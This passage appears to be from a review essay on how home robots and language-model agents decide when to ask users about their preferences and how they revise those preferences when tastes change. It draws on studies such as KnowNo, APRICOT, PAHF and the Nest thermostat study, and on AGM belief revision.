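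CRAFT's simulations also suggest that answers can help with later jobs. Each question carried a penalty of 0.5, the most a question can be worth for a single cup with *c* = 1. Asking still raised the ladder's score on new scenes, presumably because each answer covered every possible action and could be used again.

Because tastes change, the robot should repeat such questions now and then. Suppose a dislike lasts a thousand days on average, and she would want a cup every day once it ended. Suppose also that one question counts as half a missed cup. If the robot asks every *T* days, it misses about *T*/2 cups for each change of mind. Its average daily loss is then *T*/2000 for missed cups plus 0.5/*T* for questions. The total is smallest when *T* is √1000, or about 32 days.

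One question a month about tea may be tolerable, but a robot with a hundred such rules would ask about three questions a day. It should therefore first look for evidence it can gather without asking, such as a used tea bag in the bin. Pathak and Krishna include this option in their calculation. Once the penalty for a question was 6 or more, four of their six models did best by reading the arm's force data, at a penalty of 0.5, before choosing a repair. The penalty for a question should also depend on how recently the robot asked the last one. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), this penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds the current penalty.

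### Where the robot gets its probability

The formula needs a value for *p*, and a language model's own confidence may be a poor estimate of it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which corrects for this with conformal prediction. This statistical technique turns a model's scores into a set of options likely to contain the right one.

Suppose the user says, "Bring me something to drink." The language model lists four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the robot adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and the robot reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. Say these are 0.55 for coffee, 0.32 for juice, 0.08 for tea, 0.04 for water and 0.01 for something else.

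To find out how far it can trust such numbers, the robot needs a calibration set, a collection of cases with known correct answers. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each case, the robot subtracts the probability that the model gave the correct option from 1, so a high result means the model gave the correct option a low probability. The robot sorts the 400 results from lowest to highest. For a target of being right 85% of the time, it takes the 341st, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that result is 0.70, then in any new case the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Here it keeps coffee and juice, so it asks the user to choose between them. If only one option had remained, it would have acted without asking.

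The correct option is then in the set at least 85% of the time, because the cut-off included it in 85% of the old cases and new cases should be similar. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular cases collected. The guarantee holds however good the model is, but a worse model makes the robot ask more often. On requests in an office kitchen, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

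A robot can meet such a guarantee and still ask for help so often that it becomes tiresome. In 50 trials, a real arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person's taste. KnowNo reached 74% success against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when the robot never asked. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials.

The guarantee also assumes that the user answers truthfully, the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out what it chooses, and new cases resemble the calibration cases. As Derner points out, the guarantee no longer holds when the domain changes, and it concerns which options are in the set, not how harmful a mistake would be. The 15% of failures could include every drink that might cause an allergic reaction. The success rate is also an average over cases, so the robot could reach 85% across many homes and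 still do badly in hers. Calibrating it on her breakfasts alone would take more than a year at one case a day, and the early cases would be useless if she changed her mind in the meantime.

Other methods use the language model's probabilities more directly. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) considers a person who does the same task differently in two scenes. GPT-4 lists preferences that might explain the difference and gives each a probability. If none stands out, the robot asks the person. This works only if the probabilities reflect what the model can infer, and in some models they don't. Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small open models that read both images and text. When the robot arm had dropped an object, one model always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100, and another always gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could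 determine the cause.

In Derner's system, CATWAY, a model judges an instruction ten times and also gives graded scores for how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A statistical model, fitted to household instructions whose correct verdicts are known, then converts the votes and scores into probabilities. The votes alone aren't enough because they are often unanimous. If unanimous verdicts of "clear" were right 90% of the time, a robot that had to be 95% sure before acting would question every instruction, however plain. With votes alone, two of the six model configurations never carried out a clear instruction.

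With the graded scores added, CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. Its average penalty for mistakes and questions was 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included telling the model the penalties and letting it decide. In two new kinds of robot work, its penalty was clearly lower in only half the comparisons, though never clearly higher. The tests used three small models and written instructions, and no robot moved.

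### Choosing the question

Once the robot has decided to ask, it can look for the question that would tell it most. A yes/no answer is most informative when both answers are equally likely. If the probability of "yes" is *p* and the user's preference fully determines her answer, the expected information in bits is

> H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This quantity, called entropy, is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. In the tea example, before the user had accepted any coffee, the four candidate rules had probabilities of 0.4 for no tea in the morning, 0.3 for no caffeine, 0.2 for no hot drinks and 0.1 for no tea at any hour.

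| Would she be happy with... | Probability of "yes" | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| coffee in the morning? | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| decaffeinated tea in the morning? | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| iced tea in the morning? | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| tea in the afternoon? | 0.9 | 0.47 |

The question about coffee is the most informative, but it would be useless at four in the afternoon if the robot only had to decide about tea. The probability that she would welcome tea now would be 0.8 if she said yes and 1 if she said no, so with *c* = 1 the robot would serve the tea either way. A robot that only maximises information may therefore bother the user with questions whose answers don't affect what it is about to do.

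*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a separate test for when to stop asking. The robot watches two demonstrations of someone filling a fridge, and a language model proposes five preferences that fit both. Each preference starts with a probability of 0.2, and the robot makes a plan for each. It then checks whether one plan would do nearly as well as the best plan for each preference that is still likely. If so, it stops asking, even if it doesn't know which preference is correct.

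If no plan passes, the language model generates 20 yes/no questions, two for each pair of preferences. The robot estimates how a person with each preference would answer by having the model answer as that person. It then asks the question expected to give the most information and uses the answer to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

On 100 test cases with a simulated user, APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. TidyBot's method, which summarises the examples without asking questions, was right 35% of the time. When a language model ran the whole conversation, as in CLIPR, accuracy was 39% and the model asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT. It tended to ask about every possible place for one kind of food and run out of questions. A version that first listed candidate preferences but still let the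 model choose the questions reached 43%. APRICOT can't recover if all five of its candidate preferences are wrong, which may explain some of the 42% it missed.

A robot can also explore by acting. Silver and colleagues' robot tries the safe, feasible option with the highest entropy, averaged over everything it is learning about the user. In one example, a user has enjoyed *1984*. The robot would learn little by bringing *Fahrenheit 451*, another dystopian novel, because it already infers that the user would probably like it. It brings *The Double Helix* instead, learns that the user doesn't like nonfiction, and rules out *Cosmos* as well.

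Entropy doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. A drink with a 50% chance of causing an allergic reaction would be the most informative one to try, so the safety rules have to exclude it beforehand.

The system also learned from real people in a web study, where 60 participants judged a feeding robot's choices for five meals, such as the sauce and where to put the plate. After each meal, they told the system what they would have liked. From the second meal on, they clearly preferred its choices to those of a robot that didn't learn. The study shows that the answers were useful, but it doesn't test when a robot should ask, because everyone answered questions about every meal.

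### Training a language model to ask

Many home robots will probably use a language model to decide when to ask. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on eight breakfast tasks in a text simulation, where a language model played 16 invented users. Each user had about 14 preferences, such as oat milk in coffee or tea served iced, of which 5.5 applied to a typical breakfast. The robot had to prepare the meal and could ask the user anything.

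They also trained a model to ask. A "student" model prepares breakfast without access to the user's preferences, while a "teacher" model that has the full list proposes an action at each step. When their actions differ, the student writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. If adding the question makes that action clearly more probable for the student, the question becomes a training example. Otherwise, the teacher's action usually becomes the example. The student then learns to favour these examples over its original actions.

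| Model, with users it hadn't met | Questions per breakfast | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| Untrained | 2.3 | 34.3% |
| Trained to ask | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| Teacher, which knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

Patel and colleagues blame the untrained models' poor results on asking too little and then not following the answers. Not following the answers must be a large part of the problem, because even the teacher missed a third of the preferences. For example, it would fetch the butter and toast the bread, then leave the toast unbuttered. The model that asked before every action also wasted questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. All the models in the table were versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than two years old, so current models may be better at asking questions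 and following the answers.

The trained model asked 7.2 more questions per breakfast than the untrained model and met 8.6% more of about 5.5 preferences, or roughly half a preference. That is about 15 extra questions for each extra preference met, which is a lot for a single breakfast. The extra questions are worthwhile on one morning only if the burden of each is less than 0.07 of the value of a met preference. But the robot started from scratch at every breakfast. If it remembered that the user takes oat milk, the same answer would be useful every morning, and the burden per breakfast would soon be small.

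Training a model to ask more questions doesn't teach it when a question isn't worth asking. Pathak and Krishna told six models the penalty for asking a question, which ranged from 1 to 10 units. Three models asked about every failure whatever the penalty, and one asked about only 19% to 29% of failures even when the penalty was low. The two models that the researchers examined most closely also chose their questions badly. They mostly sought to confirm the cause they already favoured, and never simply asked what had gone wrong. It would be safer for a robot to measure how often its model is right and compute its own threshold for asking, as Pathak and Krishna recommend.

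Test scores can hide how heavily they penalize questions. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the average number of questions it asks per task. A robot that is right 80% of the time without asking scores 0.8. If it asks one question in every five tasks, it must be right 96% of the time to keep that score. At 0.8, an extra question raises the score only if it adds more than 0.8 correct tasks on average, and this threshold rises with the robot's score. The measure also gives a mistake about an allergy the same weight as any other mistake.

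### How people take being asked

The value of *q* has to come from people, and it varies between questions. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) cites research by Cakmak and Thomaz which found that different types of robot question burden people differently. A robot can make a question easier by offering a guess. The robot in *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) turns its best guesses into yes/no questions, such as "Do you want me to bring you a cup?", and can add its reason for suggesting them.

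Timing also matters. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people wear smart glasses while tidying away everyday objects in a laboratory arranged like a home. The questions were about habits, such as what someone usually drinks from a cup. Each person did one round where the system asked during the task, one where it asked afterwards, and one where it asked nothing and the person decided what to teach it.

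| Average rating, from 1 to 7 (higher is worse) | Questions during the task | Questions afterwards | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.09 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.56 | 5.33 | 3.94 |
| Interruption | 3.20 | 2.28 | 2.52 |

Being asked was therefore no more work overall than not being asked, and people didn't have to guess what the robot didn't know. Questions during the task seemed to interrupt more, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the three rounds wasn't statistically significant. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred none. This suggests that the robot should ask the tea drinker about tea while she is holding the cup, unless she is in a hurry.

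The participants' comments show how much *q* varies from person to person. One would rather be interrupted a few times than keep wondering whether the robot had missed something. Another wanted to answer afterwards in a comfortable place, and a third found the number of detailed questions disruptive. One person had already moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Someone else wanted to be able to pause the questions when busy, which would let the user tell the robot directly that *q* is high at that moment.

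The participants were all aged 19 to 33, and the sessions lasted about an hour. Questions that are pleasant for an hour may become irritating after a month, particularly if the robot keeps asking about things it has stopped doing. People may also lose patience if they can't tell what effect their answers had. When the system told one participant that it had remembered an answer, the participant wanted to know exactly what it had remembered. A robot that replied, "So, no tea before you've eaten, but it's fine afterwards," would let the user correct the rule before the robot served the wrong drink.

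## How can the robot tell an exception from a change of mind?

A robot that asks only when it is unsure won't ask about a rule it is confident in. If it has served the user coffee every morning for a month and she has just stopped liking it, the robot will serve coffee again and find out only when she objects. Her objection shows that the rule failed this morning but not why, and the robot needs to know the reason to decide what to bring tomorrow.

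The agent that brought drinks to Kate, the invented user who wanted tea when sleepy, failed this way twice, first over an exception and then over a change of mind. Liang and colleagues use her story to argue that an agent needs corrections as well as questions, and they support this with a proof and an experiment.

### Why questions aren't enough

The agent PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback) works in a loop. If its notes on the user don't settle a request, it asks one clarification question and stores the answer. Then it acts. If it gets the action wrong, the user corrects it, and a language model decides whether the correction contains anything personal, as "Actually, I like Sprite most now" does and "Thank you" doesn't. The model condenses any personal information into a short note, which it adds to the others or merges with a similar one.

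The proof that such an agent needs corrections starts from a simple case. Suppose a user drinks coffee and will switch to tea on one of the next 100 mornings, each equally likely. Nothing else in the kitchen changes that day, and the agent is sure of its notes, so it doesn't ask. If it also ignores corrections, its choices can't depend on when she switches. On morning 30, the probability that she has already switched is 0.3, so coffee is wrong with that probability and tea with probability 0.7. The best plan is to serve coffee for the first 50 mornings and tea for the rest, which still gives 25 wrong drinks on average. Over any long period with a single switch at an unknown time, the agent gets at least about a quarter of all rounds wrong, and about half if it never stops serving coffee.

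If the agent does use corrections, she objects once, it changes its note, and it serves tea from then on. Liang and colleagues combine this with the benefit of asking. Suppose the agent makes *T* decisions, the user changes her mind at most *K* times, and the notes leave the agent unsure in a share *γ* of the decisions. Each time it is unsure, it asks up to *k* questions with *m* possible answers each. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

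> *K* + *γT* / *m*ᵏ

If the user changes their mind twice in 100 breakfasts, and the agent is unsure on 20 breakfasts and asks one question with four possible answers on each, the number of mistakes comes to 2 + 20/4 = 7. Asking a second question on each of those 20 breakfasts lowers it to about 3.3. More questions can't remove the two mistakes caused by changes of mind, because the agent doesn't ask on those mornings.

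The bound depends on strong assumptions. All answers must be truthful, and each one must cut the probability of the wrong possibilities to at most 1/*m* of what it was. A correction must also reveal the right action for every later round until the next switch, which removes the difficulty the tea drinker's robot faces. "Tea, please" on Thursday reveals only what to bring on Thursday. If it was a one-off request and the robot rewrites its rule at once, she gets tea on Friday and has to object again. The robot has then brought two wrong drinks where a more cautious one would have brought one.

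The claim that corrections are necessary also applies only to agents that never ask about rules they are sure of. A robot that expects tastes to change can ask about a trusted rule every month or so, and may then learn of a change before the user has to complain.

### The agent that stopped asking

To test PAHF, Liang and colleagues had language models play 40 users with household requests, such as fetching a drink or putting something away. Each user had a usual preference and many exceptions. One user, Alex, normally drank black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. The researchers made the preferences unusual so that common sense wouldn't reveal them.

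The experiment had four phases, with 30 written scenarios per user in each. In the first two, the agent learned the users' preferences and then took a test without help. The researchers then reversed the preferences, so a drowsy Alex now wanted an energy drink. In the last two phases, the agent went through the original learning scenarios again with the new preferences and took a second test. A separate experiment used 20 simulated shoppers, for whom the agent had to choose one of three products or buy nothing. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios that each version got right.

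| Version of the agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks beforehand, ignores corrections | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Takes corrections, never asks | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the version that only asked questions fell to 35.7% after the change, below the 44.8% of the version with no memory. Its notes were now wrong, but they still covered every request, so its confidence was high and it rarely asked. The version without memory had no outdated notes to follow, but it also had nothing to learn from, so its rise from 32.3% to 44.8% probably means the new preferences were easier to guess.

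A stronger model didn't solve this problem. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the full version's score after the user's preference changed rose from 68.8% to 78.8%, but the score of the version that only asked questions stayed at about 35%.

In shopping, by contrast, the version that only asked did much better after the change than the one without memory. One possible reason is that a product had several features and the agent could ask only one question per purchase, so its notes may still have had gaps that gave it a reason to ask when the preferences changed.

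Questions added little once the agent received corrections. In the household test after the change, the full version scored only half a percentage point higher than the version that never asked, well within the margin of error. Questions helped mainly at the start, when they prevented a series of wrong guesses.

The simulated users made their corrections easy to interpret. In a published example, a user called Avery says herbal tea used to be the favourite but "now I prefer coffee". Users mentioned any special circumstances in their requests, such as being drowsy, and every right answer followed from the user's current rules, so nobody asked for something on a whim. A person at breakfast may say only "tea, please", and the robot has to consider several explanations.

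### Three mornings of tea

Suppose the tea drinker asks for tea one Thursday. The robot assigns probabilities to three explanations, with 0.4 for a one-off request, 0.4 for an exception it hasn't recorded (such as a cold), and 0.2 for a change of mind. A rule that was wrong from the start can count as an unrecorded exception here, since in both cases the robot is missing a condition.

Each explanation gives a different probability that she will ask for tea again on Friday. If Thursday's tea was a whim, the probability is only 0.04. If she has a cold, suppose there is a 0.5 probability that it lasts until the next morning. If she has changed her mind, she will certainly ask again. After each further request, the robot updates the explanations' probabilities by Bayes' rule, as it did with the four rules about tea, caffeine and hot drinks.

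| After tea on | One-off request | Exception | Change of mind | She wants tea the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morning | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Two mornings | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Three mornings | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

After the second request, a whim is very unlikely, but an exception and a change of mind are equally likely. After the third, a change of mind is twice as likely as an exception.

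The last column shows that the robot can often bring the right drink before it knows the explanation. After two requests, it should have tea ready on the third morning, because tea is likely under both remaining explanations. But it should wait before replacing the old rule, because if she has a cold, that rule will be right again next week.

How quickly the robot can infer this depends on how long exceptions last. If a cold continues to the next morning with a probability of 0.5, it lasts only two mornings on average. With a probability of 0.85, it lasts about a week, and the probability of a change of mind is then only 0.41 after three requests and 0.57 after seven. But an exception can also last for months. A woman who can't stand coffee during pregnancy may drink tea until the baby is born, and the robot can't distinguish this from a lasting change by counting breakfasts. It can tell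 only after the pregnancy, by whether she wants coffee again.

### Signs that settle it sooner

The robot can often do better than count mornings, because people say things that point to one explanation. "Just today" points to a one-off request, "when I have a cold" to an exception, and "from now on" to a change of mind. One of PAHF's published prompts has a language model look for such phrases. It lists "used to like X, but..." and "no longer like..." as signs of a change, and tells the model to answer "no" when the user only adds a condition, as in "I like X when tired".

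Some of the listed phrases are less reliable signs of a change of mind than they seem. In "now I prefer", "now" may mean this morning or this period of her life. "Instead of X, I prefer Y" can also be a one-time request, as in "I'd prefer tea instead of coffee". Even "from now on" expresses a plan, and people who say they are giving up coffee don't always manage it.

A cause the robot can observe may count for more than several mornings of evidence. Suppose the robot hears the user coughing when she first asks for tea. If half of her unrecorded exceptions come with a cough and only 3% of her other mornings do, the probability of an exception rises at once from 0.4 to 0.92. The robot should then pay close attention to the first morning without a cough. If she still asks for tea, she may have changed her mind, perhaps because she discovered while she had a cold that she likes tea at breakfast.

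The robot can look for causes it hasn't considered by comparing a morning when she wanted coffee with one when she wanted tea. Peng and colleagues make this kind of comparison by having GPT-4 suggest why a person behaved differently in two scenes. They tested the method on Spot, a four-legged robot, with demonstrations in which it walked straight past a shirt on the floor but went around a drill. In new scenes, Spot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, consistent with a preference for avoiding electronics. In the kitchen, the comparison might turn up a box of tissues on the table.

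But this method assumes that the user's preference stayed the same and that something in the scene explains the difference. Two mornings always differ in some way, if only in the day of the week, so if the user has changed her mind, the language model may wrongly infer an exception for Thursdays. The list of explanations should always include the possibility that her taste has changed.

A return to the old habit is strong evidence against a change of mind. Suppose someone who has come to prefer tea still has coffee one morning in 20. If the user has tea on three mornings and asks for coffee on the fourth, the probability of a change of mind falls from 0.64 to 0.15, and an exception becomes by far the best explanation. The robot can then infer that the user had tea for some temporary reason, but if it doesn't know the reason, it can't yet write a rule for next time.

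The robot can also ask the user whether her preference has changed. In the example above, if it always brings the more likely drink, its probability of being wrong the next morning is 0.42 after one request, 0.28 after two and 0.17 after three. Asking therefore prevents the most mistakes right after the first request. But the user is also least likely to know the answer then, since she can't tell how long a cold will last or whether she will still enjoy tea next week.

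The wording of the question affects what the robot learns. If the user says "yes" to "Tea again tomorrow?", the robot knows what to make tomorrow but not whether the user wants tea because of a cold or has changed their mind. It could find out by asking "Is the tea for your cold, or would you like it every morning?" An open question such as "Why tea today?" may also be easy enough to answer, since twelve people who tried Peng and colleagues' system found it much less effort to state a preference in their own words than to edit a list of features for the robot.

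The robot can use this evidence later only if it keeps it. The note "likes tea in the morning" would look the same whether it came from 30 breakfasts or from one breakfast with a cold. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory for language-model agents in which each record holds a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. After Thursday, such a record might hold the claim that she wants tea at breakfast, with one request as evidence, a possible link to her cough as the scope, and "unconfirmed" as the status. If she asks again on Friday, the robot can add to the evidence without having treated Thursday's request as a rule.

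A memory system can also filter out one-off requests at the start. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects chatbots' answers, prompts a language model to reject any "preference" that was really a single request for help. The model sees the user's exact words and the period the preference is supposed to cover. This keeps the memory tidy, but the robot should still keep a record of Thursday's tea, because the second request is informative only if the robot remembers the first.

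### How quickly to forget

A simpler robot doesn't look for explanations at all. It keeps a running estimate of how likely the user is to want tea and gives recent mornings more weight than old ones:

> new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × today

Here "today" is 1 if she wanted tea and 0 if she didn't, and *a* sets how quickly the robot forgets. The robot serves tea whenever the estimate is above 0.5. If *a* is 1, it goes by what she wanted yesterday. If *a* is 0.1, each morning's weight halves about once a week.

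Suppose the estimate starts at 0, after months without any tea. The table shows how many wrong drinks the robot brings in three situations.

| Rate of forgetting | Tea on one morning only | A cold with five mornings of tea | A lasting change to tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *a* = 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| *a* = 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Copying yesterday works best after a lasting change but doubles the number of wrong drinks from each whim. The best rate therefore depends on how often the user has whims and how often she changes her mind. If she has one whim a month and one change of mind a year, the robot that copies yesterday brings 25 wrong drinks a year, the middle one 14 and the slowest to forget 19. If she never has whims but switches every month, the totals are 12, 24 and 84, so the robot should copy yesterday. CRAFT also forgets very slowly, and it kept choosing the white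 plate after its simulated user had switched to the blue one.

No rate handles the cold well, because this robot treats it as two changes of mind, first to tea and then back to coffee. It will make the same mistakes during her next cold. A robot that has stored "tea when she has a cold" can bring tea as soon as it hears her cough and return to coffee when she has recovered.

Discounting evidence by its age would also erase that exception. If the evidence from each morning loses half its weight every week, what the robot learned during a cold in January has practically no weight by November, even if she has had no other cold that could contradict it. The robot could instead let its evidence about colds fade only on mornings when she has one. This protects the exception, but if her taste during colds changes, the robot may need several winters to notice.

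Some systems forget old evidence at two rates at once. The chatbot memory in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) tracks preferences such as the length and formality of answers. It keeps an average over a short recent window and a slower average that reflects the longer trend, and it treats a large gap between them as a sign of change. After three mornings of tea, the short-window average is 1, while a slow average with *a* = 0.1 has only reached 0.27. The gap appears quickly, but it would be the same if the user drank tea on those mornings because of a cold, so it is a better reason to ask the user than to rewrite the rule.

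### How often people's interests change

The probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the tea example are invented, and a real robot would need an estimate of how often people change their minds. The best available figures come from *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which traced how interests developed over 30 days in social media records of what people watched, liked and skipped. Of 1,554 sustained trajectories, each following one user's interest in one category, 77% were reinforced, meaning the user kept coming back to the category. Another 13% faded, 8% grew into a new focus, and 1% were short bursts.

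This suggests that a robot should expect most preferences to last from one month to the next, but a sizeable minority to shift. Fading interests outnumbered growing ones, and they are harder to detect for a robot that waits for requests. Someone who starts to like tea will ask for it, but someone who slowly loses interest in her afternoon biscuit may just leave it on the plate.

The figures are a poor guide to individual people, however, because each "user" in the records mixes several people's histories. The data come from *GISTBench* (2026), which protected people's privacy by pooling the histories of at least ten people with similar interests, shuffling them, and drawing each synthetic user's history from the pool. If one person in a pool of ten equally active people drops an interest overnight, the pool's activity in that category falls by only a tenth. A sudden change of mind can therefore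 look like a gentle decline or no change at all.

The low share of bursts doesn't show that one-off requests are rare, because Jiang and colleagues counted only sustained trajectories and treated isolated contradictions as noise when they built their user profiles. They also acknowledge that a burst may reflect a passing need, curiosity about some event or the start of a lasting interest. The robot faces much the same possibilities after the first cup of tea. The records also don't show why an interest faded. The person may have lost interest, been busy that month, or seen fewer videos on the subject.

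### The thermostat and the visiting daughter

The Nest thermostat couldn't tell an exception from a new habit. It went on sale in 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to learn its schedule from its owners' adjustments. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 homes that had one, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

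One owner was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He complained that it followed the clock and "we don't live by the clock." His pregnant daughter had come to visit, and the family had turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The Nest treated this as the new routine and repeated it every day.

Another owner had the opposite problem and called the Nest "arrogant". This owner chose 75 degrees for an evening, and the thermostat later changed it back. Slower learning might have helped the first owner, but it wouldn't have helped the second, who wanted a one-off request to last until bedtime. A robot makes the same mistake if it brings tea at half past seven, as the user asked, and then refills her cup with coffee.

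Yang and Newman name nine people for whom the thermostat's learning worked well enough and eight for whom it didn't. Many of the nine had regular schedules or steady temperatures. Most interviewees were men with technical jobs who had paid $249 for the thermostat, so they were probably more patient with it than the average household.

Several owners changed their behaviour to suit the Nest. One had played with the new dial so much in the first week that the learned schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and from then on made at most three adjustments a day, so that the Nest wouldn't learn the wrong thing. The tea drinker might also stop asking for tea on a whim if she has found that asking once makes the robot bring it for a week. The robot would then see regular behaviour and take it as evidence that its rule was right.

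The Nest learned only from changes to its settings. A home robot could also notice that a guest was staying or hear the user say that the tea was for her throat. Yang and Newman doubt that more sensors would be enough, because some events are too rare to form a pattern and some behaviour is unpredictable. They suggest "exception flagging", in which the machine learns from everything by default and the user marks the few actions it should ignore. The tea drinker could simply add "but don't read anything into it" to her request.

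Yang and Newman point out the weakness of this idea, which is that people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception. It may be easier to tell afterwards, but Yang and Newman weren't sure how or when a machine should ask people to look back. A natural time to ask would be when the user returns to the old habit. When the daughter has gone home, or the user asks for coffee again after five days of tea, the robot can ask about the change, for example, "Was the tea because of your cold?" By then the user knows the answer, and the robot can use it to decide what to bring the next time she starts coughing.

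## How should the rules be rewritten after a change of mind?

Suppose the user has asked for tea three mornings in a row, and the robot asks whether the tea is for her cold. "No," she says, "I've come to like tea in the morning." The robot now has to change its note, "no tea in the morning", and it could do so in several ways.

| Edit | What the robot stores afterwards | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
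| Delete | Nothing | The robot misheard, and she never said it |
| Overwrite | "Tea in the morning" | She changed her mind, and her old taste no longer matters |
| Narrow | "No black tea in the morning" | The rule covered teas she likes |
| Add an exception | "No tea in the morning, unless she has a cold" | The rule fails in one kind of context |
| Mark as superseded | "No tea in the morning", replaced on 3 April by "Tea in the morning" | She changed her mind, and her old taste may still matter |
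| Mark as withdrawn | "No tea in the morning", with the label "don't use or mention" | She wants the robot to stop acting on it |

If the robot deletes the old note, it may simply write it again. It probably also keeps a log of breakfasts, which contains months of coffee and no tea, and a language model summarising that log in May could easily produce "no tea in the morning" a second time. Overwriting the note has a similar weakness, because the new note doesn't show that the old breakfasts belong to an earlier taste. Keeping the old rule, marked as superseded and dated, preserves that information.

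### Giving up as little as possible

The dominant theory of how to change beliefs is known as AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents beliefs as a set of sentences that also includes everything that follows from them. To contract the set by a sentence is to remove it, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. To revise the set *K* by a new sentence *p*, the robot first contracts by the opposite of *p* and then adds *p*:

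> K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

A contraction should remove as little as possible, but there is often more than one way to do that. When the user asks for tea, a robot with the strict rule "she never wants tea in the morning" can give up either the rule or its belief that it is morning. Giving up both would remove more than necessary. AGM uses a ranking called entrenchment to choose, and the lowest-ranked beliefs are given up first. Here, the belief that it is morning should clearly outrank the rule. Gärdenfors proposed that beliefs with more explanatory power, such as natural laws, should outrank single facts. That seems wrong for tastes, since a user can overturn a general rule about herself in one sentence.

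If the robot stores the rule as a default, one cup of tea doesn't contradict it. The conflict arises only when she says something about her mornings in general, such as "Green tea is fine in the morning."

How much the robot then loses depends on how it stores its beliefs. In AGM, the objections to English Breakfast, mint and green tea are separate beliefs, so the robot can drop the one about green tea and keep the others. But a real robot stores a few sentences, which logicians call a belief base, and works out the rest when it needs them. If "no tea in the morning" is the only relevant sentence in the base, the robot has to drop the whole rule, and it may then serve her English Breakfast. To avoid this, it has to write a new, narrower rule.

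AGM's formal requirements for revision are also weaker than the principle "give up as little as possible". They allow a robot to respond to any contradiction by discarding everything it believed and keeping only the new sentence and its consequences. For example, it could learn that she likes green tea and forget how she wants her shirts folded. Later theories also require that a change affect only beliefs related to the new information.

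AGM also requires the robot to always add the new sentence to its beliefs. A robot needs to be more cautious, since it may overhear a television drama. In a variant called credibility-limited revision, the robot revises its beliefs only if it judges the input credible.

### Was the rule wrong, or has she changed?

AGM suits a world that stays the same while we learn more about it. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991), Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that bringing beliefs up to date after the world has changed is a different operation, which they called "update". They kept "revision" for new information about a static world, and showed that AGM's requirements need drastic changes to describe update.

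The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book on the table, you can conclude that there is no magazine. If someone instead puts a book on the table and tells you so, you can't conclude that, because the magazine may already have been there.

The user's remarks about tea differ in the same way. Suppose that in January and February the robot offered her black tea on six mornings and green tea on two, and she refused all eight. In April she says either "I never minded green tea" or "I've come to like tea."

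| | "I never minded green tea" | "I've come to like tea" |
|---|---|---|
| Six refusals of black tea | Still show what she wants | Show what she wanted until she changed |
| Two refusals of green tea | Need another explanation, such as a drink she had already had | Show what she wanted until she changed |
| Black tea tomorrow | Unwelcome | Probably welcome |
| Green tea tomorrow | Welcome | Probably welcome |

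If she says "I never minded green tea," the robot has to correct its account of the past. If it had inferred from her two refusals of green tea that she dislikes bitter drinks, it has to reconsider that too. "I've come to like tea" confirms the robot's account of January, because it implies that she didn't always like tea.

Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each belief, which makes the two edits easy to write down. After the correction, the robot removes "no green tea in January". After the change of mind, it keeps "no tea in January" and adds "tea in April". Models of changes in the law have similarly needed explicit times because some laws apply retroactively.

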